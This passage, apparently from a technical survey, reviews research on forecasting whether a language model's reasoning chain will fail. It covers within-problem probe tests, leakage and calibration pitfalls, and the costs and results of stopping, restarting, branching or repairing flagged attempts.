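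The two experiments disagree at later positions. David's probe stayed at around 0.8 past 100 tokens, while the score in the reconstruction had already collapsed by token 16. The reconstruction used a different model and a token limit 64 times as high, and either could explain the difference. The reconstruction is strong evidence that a pooled score of 0.85 is possible without any information about the attempt, but weaker evidence that this was true of the original score.

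Bulut searched for information about the attempt after the main analysis and found a little. Subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training removes most of what identifies the problem. A probe trained this way was still at chance after four tokens, but it scored 0.556 after 32 and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Separate probes for each problem scored 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens on three of the 22 problems. These three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, failing attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model answered without reasoning.

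Bulut tested early signals only in small models and on mathematics problems, and used larger models and science questions only to test the difficulty score. These results don't apply directly to probes that check an intermediate answer, such as the one Zhang and colleagues trained. Bulut predicts that a within-problem test would lower those probes' scores considerably, but nobody has yet reported one.

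### Evidence that attempts can be told apart

The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from Kirin, who compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. His main results are from the small model Ouro-RLTT. His probe used the first 48 tokens of each attempt on the logic questions, the first 96 on the word problems, and the first 32 for a related model.

| Test | Pairs | Right attempt scored higher | 95% interval |
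|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions, planned test | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Same questions, all available pairs | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Earlier set of logic questions | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| School-level word problems | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Logic questions, related model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The probe clearly does better than chance on the logic questions. On word problems and on the related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the results could reflect either guessing or a modest signal.

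On the logic questions, the probe seems mostly to detect attempts that will answer early. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer before the right one did, and the probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly. It ranked only 52% of the other 52 pairs correctly. This pattern resembles the two problems on which Bulut found short failing attempts, so an early forecaster may mainly catch attempts in which the model is about to answer too soon. It does not need hidden states to do so, since a simple classifier using the words and letter sequences in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

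Kirin also measured how much the choice of baseline matters. On the second set of logic questions, adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the gain fell to 0.053, though Kirin had also changed how the classifier combined its inputs. The smaller gain was uncertain, since its confidence interval excluded zero in only 16 of the 31 ways of dividing the questions for cross-validation.

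Yuan and colleagues also found that, in some models, right and wrong attempts at the same problem differed, but only in finished chains. Each ordinary model had just 13 to 24 problems with both right and wrong attempts.

Choosing one of several attempts is a practical test of the same ability. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, the chosen attempt was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick, at 70% compared with 72%.

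Token probabilities show the same split. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty in five reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics and science questions. Every measure was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. In GPT-OSS-20B, all four were near chance at the second task. Information about whether the model tends to get the question right was available early in the response, while the weaker information about whether a particular attempt was correct was concentrated near the end. This makes it hard to forecast early whether an attempt will succeed, but the measures may still help check an almost finished answer.

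The most encouraging figures come from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates confidence by comparing an attempt with similar past ones. Its AUROC, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models, was 0.79 for pairs of attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, compared with 0.74 for the models' stated confidence. But one question in a pair may still be harder for a particular model, so this control is weaker than comparing attempts at the same question.

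A forecaster can rank attempts well and still not improve a decision. Zhou and colleagues describe five attempts at a question, four with the same wrong answer and one with the right one. If the right attempt scores 2 and the others score 1, the ranking is perfect, but the wrong answer still wins a weighted vote 4 to 2. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven kinds of weighted voting with eight models on five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain majority vote.

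### Leakage

Leakage means that a forecaster gets information during testing that it would not have in actual use. Kirin's audit of his own earlier results lists ways this can happen.

His first logic tests cut each response just before the line with the final answer. For about 90% of the questions, at least one attempt had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may only have been checking an answer.

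On school-level word problems, an attempt to prevent leakage made it worse. Kirin cut the text where the correct number first appeared, to keep that number out of the probe's input. But if a wrong solution never contained the number, the text continued to the final-answer line. Where the text ended therefore depended on the outcome the probe was supposed to predict.

In his later tests, he cut every response after the same number of tokens. He chose the longest prefix length at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, used a program to exclude the responses that had, and read 20 prefixes himself. The program missed one answer format, which affected 15 responses in the main test, but removing them did not change the result.

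Related items can also end up in both the training and the test data. In an earlier paper, Kirin built several examples from each source item and split them at random, so the training set contained close relatives of the test examples. The damage from this mistake varies. Splitting by chain instead of by problem barely changed the AUROC for Subhnil and colleagues, but their probe was trained on tens of thousands of problems. Leakage would more easily distort the results of a small study.

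The token limit can leak into the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. With a limit of 224 tokens, Kirin's original procedure marked 747 of 2,400 answers to word problems as wrong when they were right, and many of these errors came from the limit. Doubling the limit raised accuracy so much that the test data contained only 21 wrong answers, fewer than the minimum of 30 he had set.

Grading errors are not always this serious. Subhnil and colleagues found that their program had marked some correct answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "true" instead of "yes". Correcting these labels changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

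A comparison can also be unfair without any leak. Kirin combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a handful of simple features, then compressed them together. In one dataset the simple features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was effectively the probe alone. Showing that hidden states add something to the simple features requires checking that the combined classifier uses both.

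### Calibration under new conditions

A forecaster that ranks attempts correctly can still give useless alarms in a new domain. Suppose correct attempts score about 0.8 and wrong ones about 0.4 in the original domain, and the alarm goes off below 0.6. If every score drops by 0.3 in a new domain, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the alarm goes off for every attempt.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues saw this in tests posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They compared probes, word-based classifiers and GPT-5.2 on nine tasks, most of which involve predicting or recognising some property of Qwen3-32B's chains. They set each alarm threshold on validation data and kept it fixed for the final test. One task was to detect when the model had adopted a user's opinion. Linear probes did well on the moral dilemmas they were trained on but fell to chance on judgments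 about sarcasm. Their AUROC fell less, which suggests that much of the drop came from the threshold.

Their clearest example is predicting the model's uncertainty about its answer partway through a chain. The best probe explained 42% of the variation in the original domain. On four other sets of questions, its typical error was larger than that of always predicting the average. The level of uncertainty across these sets ranged from about 0.03 on reading-comprehension questions to 0.45 on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The probe may have ranked prefixes sensibly within each set, but its predictions were on the wrong scale.

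A forecaster can also be well calibrated on average and still make large errors on particular kinds of failure. The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues gave probabilities that were off by only about one to two percentage points on average, but it missed most of the chains that had become unrecoverable partway through.

Recalibration is simple if graded attempts from the new setting are available, since it only requires refitting the two parameters in Platt scaling. It cannot help if the forecaster's ranking has failed.

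### Transfer to new domains, models and lengths

Some rankings carry over to new tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict, from a single hidden state, whether a model would be right if it had to answer at once. They trained probes on each of 25 reasoning tasks and tested them on all the others. The probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of training and test tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type, such as two logic tasks, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer from arithmetic to other types was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.60.

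*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports better transfer for a probe that decides when a model should decline to answer. A probe trained on school-level word problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. Performance dropped somewhat more in the other direction, but the probe beat every simpler method in both. The measure was accuracy on the questions the model still answered, which a forecaster can raise just by recognising hard questions. The test therefore shows that the probe is useful on new problems, but not that it can tell which attempts at them are failing.

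Other signals stop being predictive or even reverse. Althoubi used Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. In the 8B model, high probability on the answer tokens predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong answer with it on. A combination of six signals trained on one set of mathematics problems gave no improvement on four other benchmarks. Signals can also be proxies for something simpler, such as length. In one of Althoubi's tests, removing the effect of length lowered the AUROC of hedging words from 0.81 to 0.47.

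Transfer between models has been tested less. Probes need the same kind of hidden state, so a probe trained on one model usually cannot run on an unrelated one. Kirin found that probes for ranking finished answers, when transferred between closely related versions of Ouro, worked almost as well as newly trained ones. But when he used such probes to predict which of the model's own attempts were right, they scored at or below chance in a test with only 16 questions.

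The prediction target also matters. Ivanova and colleagues trained probes on varied non-mathematical questions to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, and the probes scored above 0.90 on mathematics puzzles. Length cannot explain this result, because the researchers matched the two groups of prefixes by length. But they also discarded every prefix whose continuations disagreed, which makes the test easier than real use.

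Transfer to longer chains is the least explored. The progress probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues became much less accurate on chains over 16,000 tokens, but few studies have tested whether a probe that predicts success on short chains also works on long ones. Comparing prefixes of different lengths doesn't replace this test, because short chains drop out as the prefix grows. David's sample shrank from 1,500 chains to 566 this way, and Bulut's main test shrank from 33 at 512 tokens to 13 at 2,048. A forecaster's score can then rise or fall because the remaining problems are harder. A fair comparison uses only the chains that reach the longest prefix.

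None of these tests covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders could run a within-problem test on these models using token counts or reasoning summaries, but accurate models produce few failures to study. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, ten attempts will include both a success and a failure about 40% of the time. At 99%, the chance is about 10%, so 1,000 attempts across 100 such problems would give only about ten usable problems.

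### A checklist for a published forecaster

1. Find out what text or hidden states the forecaster used. They should end before the model states an answer, at a point that does not depend on the outcome.
2. Check what counts as a failure, and how many failures were unfinished chains or answers the grading program could not interpret. If there were many, look for results with a larger token budget.
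3. Look for an AUROC within problems, along with the number of problems that had both right and wrong attempts. Seventy pairs leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way.
4. If there was only one attempt per problem, compare the forecaster with a good predictor that uses only the question. A difficulty rating is the minimum, and a probe at the end of the prompt is a stronger test.
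5. Compare it with the best cheap signals too, including chain length, token probabilities and a trained classifier that uses the same text.
6. Make sure that all attempts at a problem, and all reworded versions of it, are on the same side of the split between training and test data.
7. Ask when the researchers chose the layer, the prefix length and the threshold. If they tried many and reported the best, only a result on fresh problems counts.
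8. Look for a test on another domain or model with the threshold left unchanged, and for the share of alarms that were false at the failure rate you expect in use.
9. Match the test to the decision. A forecaster that only recognises hard problems can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but choosing between two attempts at one problem requires a within-problem score above 0.5.

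## Acting on a forecast: continue, stop, restart or branch

A forecast helps only if acting on it does more good than harm, which depends partly on how common failure is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chains will fail, and an alarm flags 80% of those and 20% of the other 900. It flags 80 + 180 = 260 chains, of which only 31% would have failed. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 1%.

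### Costs and thresholds

Let p be the probability that a chain will fail, v the value of a right answer and c the cost of the tokens needed to finish. Stopping saves c but gives up a right answer with probability 1 − p, so it pays only when

p > 1 − c/v

If a right answer is worth ten times the computation needed to finish a chain, stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong answer is above 90%. Stopping all 260 flagged chains would save 260 units of computation but lose 180 right answers, worth 1,800 units.

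If acting on a wrong answer harms the user by an amount w, the threshold is lower, and stopping is better when p > (v − c)/(v + w). With v = 10, c = 1 and w = 20, the threshold is 30%, so stopping the flagged chains would be barely worthwhile.

Restarting discards the work done so far and begins a fresh attempt. Of the flagged chains, 69% would have succeeded if continued. If the alarm detects only that a problem is hard, a fresh attempt will also succeed about 69% of the time, so restarting wastes tokens, although the alarm can still justify giving up on the problem. If the problems are equally hard and the alarm detects faults in the attempt, a fresh attempt will succeed 90% of the time. At 10 units per right answer, the extra 21 percentage points are worth 2.1 units, which is more than the 1 extra unit needed to restart a half-finished chain instead of finishing it.

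A mild intervention, such as adding a hint to the text, justifies a lower threshold. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, assign a penalty α to each missed failure, β to each needless interruption and γ to the monitor's computation. If γ is negligible and the hint always works, interrupting is worthwhile when the probability of failure, p, exceeds β/(α + β). For the alarm above, α would have to be at least 2.25 times β.

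But hints don't always work. Khan and Khan had Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, check its own recent steps for loops and drift, and added advice when the check flagged a problem. On tasks that tend to provoke loops, this cut repetition by 52% to 62% for about 11% more computation. On more structured tasks, such as decisions about databases, the advice made no difference or did harm. The main test had only three runs per condition, and less repetition doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers.

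### Stopping when the answer has settled

A model that has already reached its final answer can stop reasoning without losing accuracy. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear probe trained to estimate, after each step, whether the model would give the same answer now as after its full chain. The model stops when the probe's score, averaged over ten steps, reaches a threshold.

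The method chooses that threshold so that stopping early rarely changes the answer. Simplified a little, it works as follows:

1. Choose the highest acceptable share of changed answers, ε.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, and count how many answers on a separate set of calibration problems would change if the model stopped there.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing so few changes if the true share were ε. For k changes in n problems, this p-value is P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k).
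4. If the p-value is at most ε, accept the threshold and test a slightly lower one. Otherwise, use the last threshold accepted.

Wu and colleagues used 450 calibration problems. With ε = 10%, the procedure might run like this:

| Threshold | Answers changed, of 450 | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | below 0.001 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 35 | 0.06 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 40 | 0.24 | Reject, and use 0.90 |

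At a threshold of 0.85, only 8.9% of answers changed, but a true rate of 10% could easily produce that result by chance. Allowing for this when choosing the threshold gives at least a 90% chance that it will change no more than 10% of answers on new problems of the same kind.

The guarantee covers agreement with the full-length answer, which may be wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried a probe that predicts correctness, but it was overconfident, partly because the model could not solve some problems however long it reasoned. Agreement is a safer target because even a wrong answer can stop changing. Ending the reasoning at that point saves the tokens the model would have used to justify the wrong answer.

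The tests covered three open models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. On 50 held-out problems similar to the calibration problems, the method cut reasoning by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. With the distilled Qwen model on three standard benchmarks, it cut reasoning by at most 20%, and on one of them it did no better than a fixed token budget. The guarantee does not cover these benchmarks, because their problems come from a different source than the calibration set, but the agreement probe still mostly stayed within its target error rates.

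### Stopping on problems beyond the model's reach

Stopping early on problems that the model will never solve could also save tokens. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested two monitors that try to detect such problems, using four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

One monitor counts confident phrases in the chain, such as "I think that's it", and uncertain ones, such as "I might be wrong". If the uncertain ones have been more frequent for too much of the chain so far, it stops the model and prompts it for a brief outline of an approach. The other monitor applies a linear classifier to the hidden state at the end of the question. If the classifier predicts failure, the monitor makes the model begin its response by admitting that it can't solve the problem, so the model never starts the long chain.

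The headline reduction in tokens, 62.7% to 93.6%, is measured only on questions the model got wrong, using the better monitor for each model. The table also gives the savings over all questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Model and monitor | Tokens saved on wrong answers | Tokens saved on all questions | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, phrases | 62.7% | 20.8% | 0 |
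| GPT-OSS-20B, hidden state | 17.4% | 5.8% | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, phrases | 37.7% | 8.9% | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, hidden state | 69.7% | 16.4% | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, phrases | 80.4% | 39.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, hidden state | 86.2% | 42.4% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B, phrases | 55.4% | 16.5% | 0 |
| QwQ-32B, hidden state | 93.6% | 27.9% | 0 |

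Even the smaller savings are hard to interpret. The 8B model averaged 4,030 tokens per question, so nearly all its chains must have hit the limit, yet 76.9% of its answers were marked correct. The accuracy figures therefore seem to come from runs with a higher limit than the runs used for the token counts.

The phrase monitor's results also look too good. For three of the four models, it stopped every failure and no successes, but in a separate test the same kind of signal distinguished failures from successes only 84% to 89% of the time for those models. The main test covered about 120 competition problems, so the perfect results may be partly luck.

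The hidden-state monitor reads only the question, so it can only estimate difficulty. That is enough for this purpose, since every attempt at a problem the model can't solve wastes tokens. Telling the models they could give up on hard problems had almost no effect. The forced opening also didn't always work on GPT-OSS-20B, which sometimes retracted its admission and started reasoning again.

### Pruning weak attempts before a vote

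When a user can afford many attempts at one problem, a forecaster can stop the weak ones early and let the others vote. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, call their version DeepConf. It measures confidence at each token as

C = −(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ

summed over the k most likely tokens. C is high when the model strongly prefers one token, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, C is 3.46, while four tokens at 0.25 give 1.39.

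DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its least confident window. For each new problem, the model first completes 16 attempts. The aggressive version sets its cutoff so that only the most confident 10% of these would pass, and the cautious version so that 90% would. DeepConf stops any later attempt as soon as its windowed confidence drops below the cutoff. It takes a confidence-weighted vote among the surviving attempts, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weight or the model has made 512 attempts.

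The table shows results on AIME 2025, with the tokens saved compared with a plain vote among 512 full attempts.

| Model | Plain vote | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 81.4%, saves 41% | 86.4%, saves 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 80.2%, saves 34% | 80.2%, saves 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 97.0%, saves 56% | 97.9%, saves 85% |

DeepConf sets its cutoff using attempts at the same problem, so recognising that a problem is hard can't help it choose between attempts. The 8B model's gain of about four points is therefore evidence that confidence carries some information about the attempt itself. Qwen3-32B shows no such gain. On another competition, the aggressive version lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.8% to 92.0%, and Fu and colleagues warn that aggressive filtering can backfire when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

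The savings are large partly because the baseline uses so many tokens. A single attempt by GPT-OSS-120B used about 21,000 tokens and was right 91.8% of the time. Even the aggressive version used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, nearly 80 times as many. Part of the saving comes from ending the vote once the attempts agree, which doesn't require a forecast for each attempt. The paper's best-known accuracy, 99.9%, comes from a version that filters attempts only after they finish, so it saves no tokens.

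With fewer attempts, the benefit may disappear. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 attempts per question and found that this kind of filtering barely changed the vote's outcome, except when it removed 90% of the attempts and left few to vote. Similarly, Althoubi found no weighted vote that clearly beat a plain majority.

### Continuing or starting again

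If a chain isn't finished after several thousand tokens, the user can let it continue or restart it. Bulut compared the two options in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, again using mathematics problems and the small models Ministral-3 and Gemma-4. He cut chains off at various points and sampled continuations of up to 1,024 reasoning tokens from each. He also ran fresh attempts with budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. He could then compare a continuation from token 2,048 with a fresh attempt of 3,072 tokens, whose solve rate he estimated from the neighbouring budgets.

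The sharpest comparison used 13 long prefixes from Ministral-3. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where the total budgets could be matched exactly, by a median of 31 percentage points. But fresh attempts with the largest budget reached a 75% solve rate on 11 of the 13 problems, and they did at least as well as the continuations on nine of the 13. The prefixes mostly saved tokens and rarely led to solutions that fresh attempts couldn't reach. Among all 178 combinations of problem and model, Bulut found only one where a prefix gave a clear benefit that a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens couldn't.

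All 13 prefixes were promising, with at least three quarters of their continuations succeeding. These results therefore provide little evidence for continuing a chain that an alarm has flagged as failing. For promising prefixes, the comparison understates the advantage of continuing, because the model has already generated the prefix when the user decides. Continuing from token 2,048 uses up to 1,024 more reasoning tokens, while the matching restart uses up to 3,072.

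### Reading a restart curve

A restart curve shows how often fresh attempts succeed as the token budget grows. Bulut drew these curves for about 40 problems per model, excluding those the model could solve almost at once. Ministral-3 mostly needed more tokens. It solved 0% of its problems with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. More tokens hardly helped Gemma-4 within this range, where it stayed at 10% to 12%.

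For a new kind of problem, a user could take some examples with known answers and run several fresh attempts at each of three or four token budgets. If accuracy is still rising at the usual budget, the user should raise the budget before stopping or restarting anything. If accuracy is flat and close to zero, the tokens would be better used on a stronger model.

When the curve is flat at an intermediate level, a system should make several attempts and choose an answer by vote or with a program that can check the answers. Such problems are common. Bulut increased the number of attempts from four to eight in 148 cases where one to three of the first four had succeeded. In 55 of them, three to five of the eight attempts succeeded.

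Four attempts per budget are too few to judge a single problem. If the true solve rate is 50%, at least three of four attempts will succeed 31% of the time. Eighteen of Gemma-4's 40 individual curves fell at some point as the budget grew. Averaging over a set of similar problems gives a more dependable curve.

Outsiders could use this method on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because it needs only the answers and some way to vary how long the model reasons. Effort settings would be a rough substitute for exact limits on reasoning length.

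### Branching at an uncertain point

Branching keeps the prefix and tries several ways to continue it. Zhu and colleagues built GUARD after finding that entropy rises where chains go wrong. It branches at the start of a paragraph if the entropy there is higher than at 90% of the earlier tokens in the same chain. The model then writes three continuations of 200 tokens each. One is its ordinary continuation, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy.

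GUARD stops branching once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget. If the model then generates "Wait", GUARD replaces the word with the marker that ends the reasoning, which forces an answer.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | With GUARD | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 45.0% | 6,600 → 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 59.8% | 6,000 → 6,700 |
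| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 71.3% | 6,600 → 7,500 |

These are averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Output grew by 11% to 14%, though the actual increase is larger if that figure leaves out the discarded continuations.

Much of the improvement depends on answering before the budget runs out. Without the end-of-budget rule, the 7B model's accuracy was 53.0%, and its gain shrank from 8.5 points to 1.7. Branching also helps, since removing any one of the three continuations lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points. But a chain that branches can run longer and so depend more on the end-of-budget rule, which means these tests can't fully separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues would have to test the rule without any branching to show how much the branches add.

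Choosing the continuation with the lowest entropy can also select a bad one, because a model can assign high probability to a false step, and repetitive loops have very low entropy.

### When detection does not bring repair

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error-detecting probe to fix errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The probe had worked best on the 3B model.

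They first tried steering, which changes the hidden states while the model writes. If w is the direction the probe associates with error, scaled to length 1, steering replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h along w, and larger values reverse it. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8.

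Using the probe to select an attempt worked no better, although resampling itself helped. With 12 attempts per problem, the 3B model produced at least one right answer on 88% of problems. A majority vote was right on 75%, 13 points more than the attempt the probe selected. For the 7B model, the gap was five points.

Yuan and colleagues found that asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Asking for revisions only to answers the researchers knew were wrong raised accuracy by just one point. A perfect error detector would have helped little here, because the models could correct few of the errors it found.

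In the last test, called patching, the researchers copied hidden states from a correct attempt into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the states outright cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new states cut it to zero. The 7B model stayed at 33% after replacement and fell to 7% with the equal blend. But subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%. The rounded percentages suggest about 15 problems, so the gain would be only two more problems solved.

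Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can indicate a problem but can't be used to fix it. The steering and revision tests support only the narrower conclusion that these ways of using the probe don't help these models. The patching test is weaker evidence, because inserting hidden states from a different text can disrupt a model whether or not those states cause its errors.

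The lack of success with Qwen2.5 may also depend on the model family. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied failures caused by rewording a question without changing its meaning. Patching undid 71.7% of them in Llama-3, 5.0% in Mistral and none in Qwen. However, these failures are simpler than errors in a long chain, because the original question provides a matching run to copy from.

### Which failures can be fixed

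The right response to a failure depends on why the attempt failed. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes et al., 2026) compared retrying with four other interventions on 1,423 problems that small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) had failed at least once. Retrying was enough for 43% of the problems, and none of the interventions worked for 20%. For the other 37%, retrying failed at least half the time and another intervention succeeded at least five percentage points more often.

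One of the other interventions raises the temperature at a single suspicious point in the chain. The rest combine the model's token scores with those of an ancestor, the version of the model from before its reasoning training:

score = 0.7 × model's score + 0.3 × ancestor's score

Combining the model's scores with its ancestor's can change which token is most likely. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a score of 2.0 and the right one 1.5, while the ancestor gives them 0 and 2.0. With weights of 0.7 on the model and 0.3 on the ancestor, the combined scores are 1.40 for the wrong token and 1.65 for the right one. Changing the temperature would leave the wrong token ahead, because it divides both of the model's scores by the same number.

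Islah and colleagues then tried to choose the intervention from the failed attempts alone. Their rule uses token probabilities, not the meaning of the text. If the model's probabilities differ from its ancestor's throughout the chain, the rule combines the two models' scores at every token. If the difference is concentrated at one point, the rule combines the scores only there. If the model is especially uncertain at that point, the rule raises the temperature.

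| Problems | Success from retrying | Success from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 37% where another intervention did better | 16.3% | 28.5% |
| All failed problems | 37.2% | 37.3% |

The rule gained 12.2 points on the middle group and lost 7.2 on the rest, so overall it did no better than retrying. To benefit from it, a user would have to know which group a problem belongs to, and the researchers could tell only by trying every intervention. The 12.2-point gain may also be too high, because unlucky retries will have put some problems in the middle group.

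Even so, the features gave some indication of when to retry. Retrying rescued 65.1% of the problems in one group defined by the features and 39.6% in another. Deciding only whether another attempt is worthwhile may be a more realistic goal than choosing the best repair.

Further training seems to have a similar limit. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) separates failures in which a model could carry out a solution but didn't find it from failures in which it could do neither. Training repaired 20% to 24% of the first kind and 7% to 10% of the second, depending on the training method.

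### Handing exact computation to tools

For long exact calculations, it may be better to remove the risky steps than to watch for errors in them. If a model makes a harmful mistake on 1% of steps and has to complete 100, it succeeds about 37% of the time. If it writes a correct program for 90 of the steps and does the other 10 itself, it succeeds about 90% of the time. This doesn't require an alarm, because the user knows from the task that the calculation is long.

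On Guo and colleagues' list puzzles, letting models call an exact solver helped far more than encouraging longer reasoning. External tools can also help once several attempts have finished, and Fu and colleagues cite a method that uses them to remove logically inconsistent attempts before a vote.

But a tool can't correct a wrong plan, and in Hegde's sample of failed word problems, wrong plans were nearly twice as common as computation errors. If a model multiplies Janet's 16 eggs by the three she eats instead of subtracting, a calculator will return 48.
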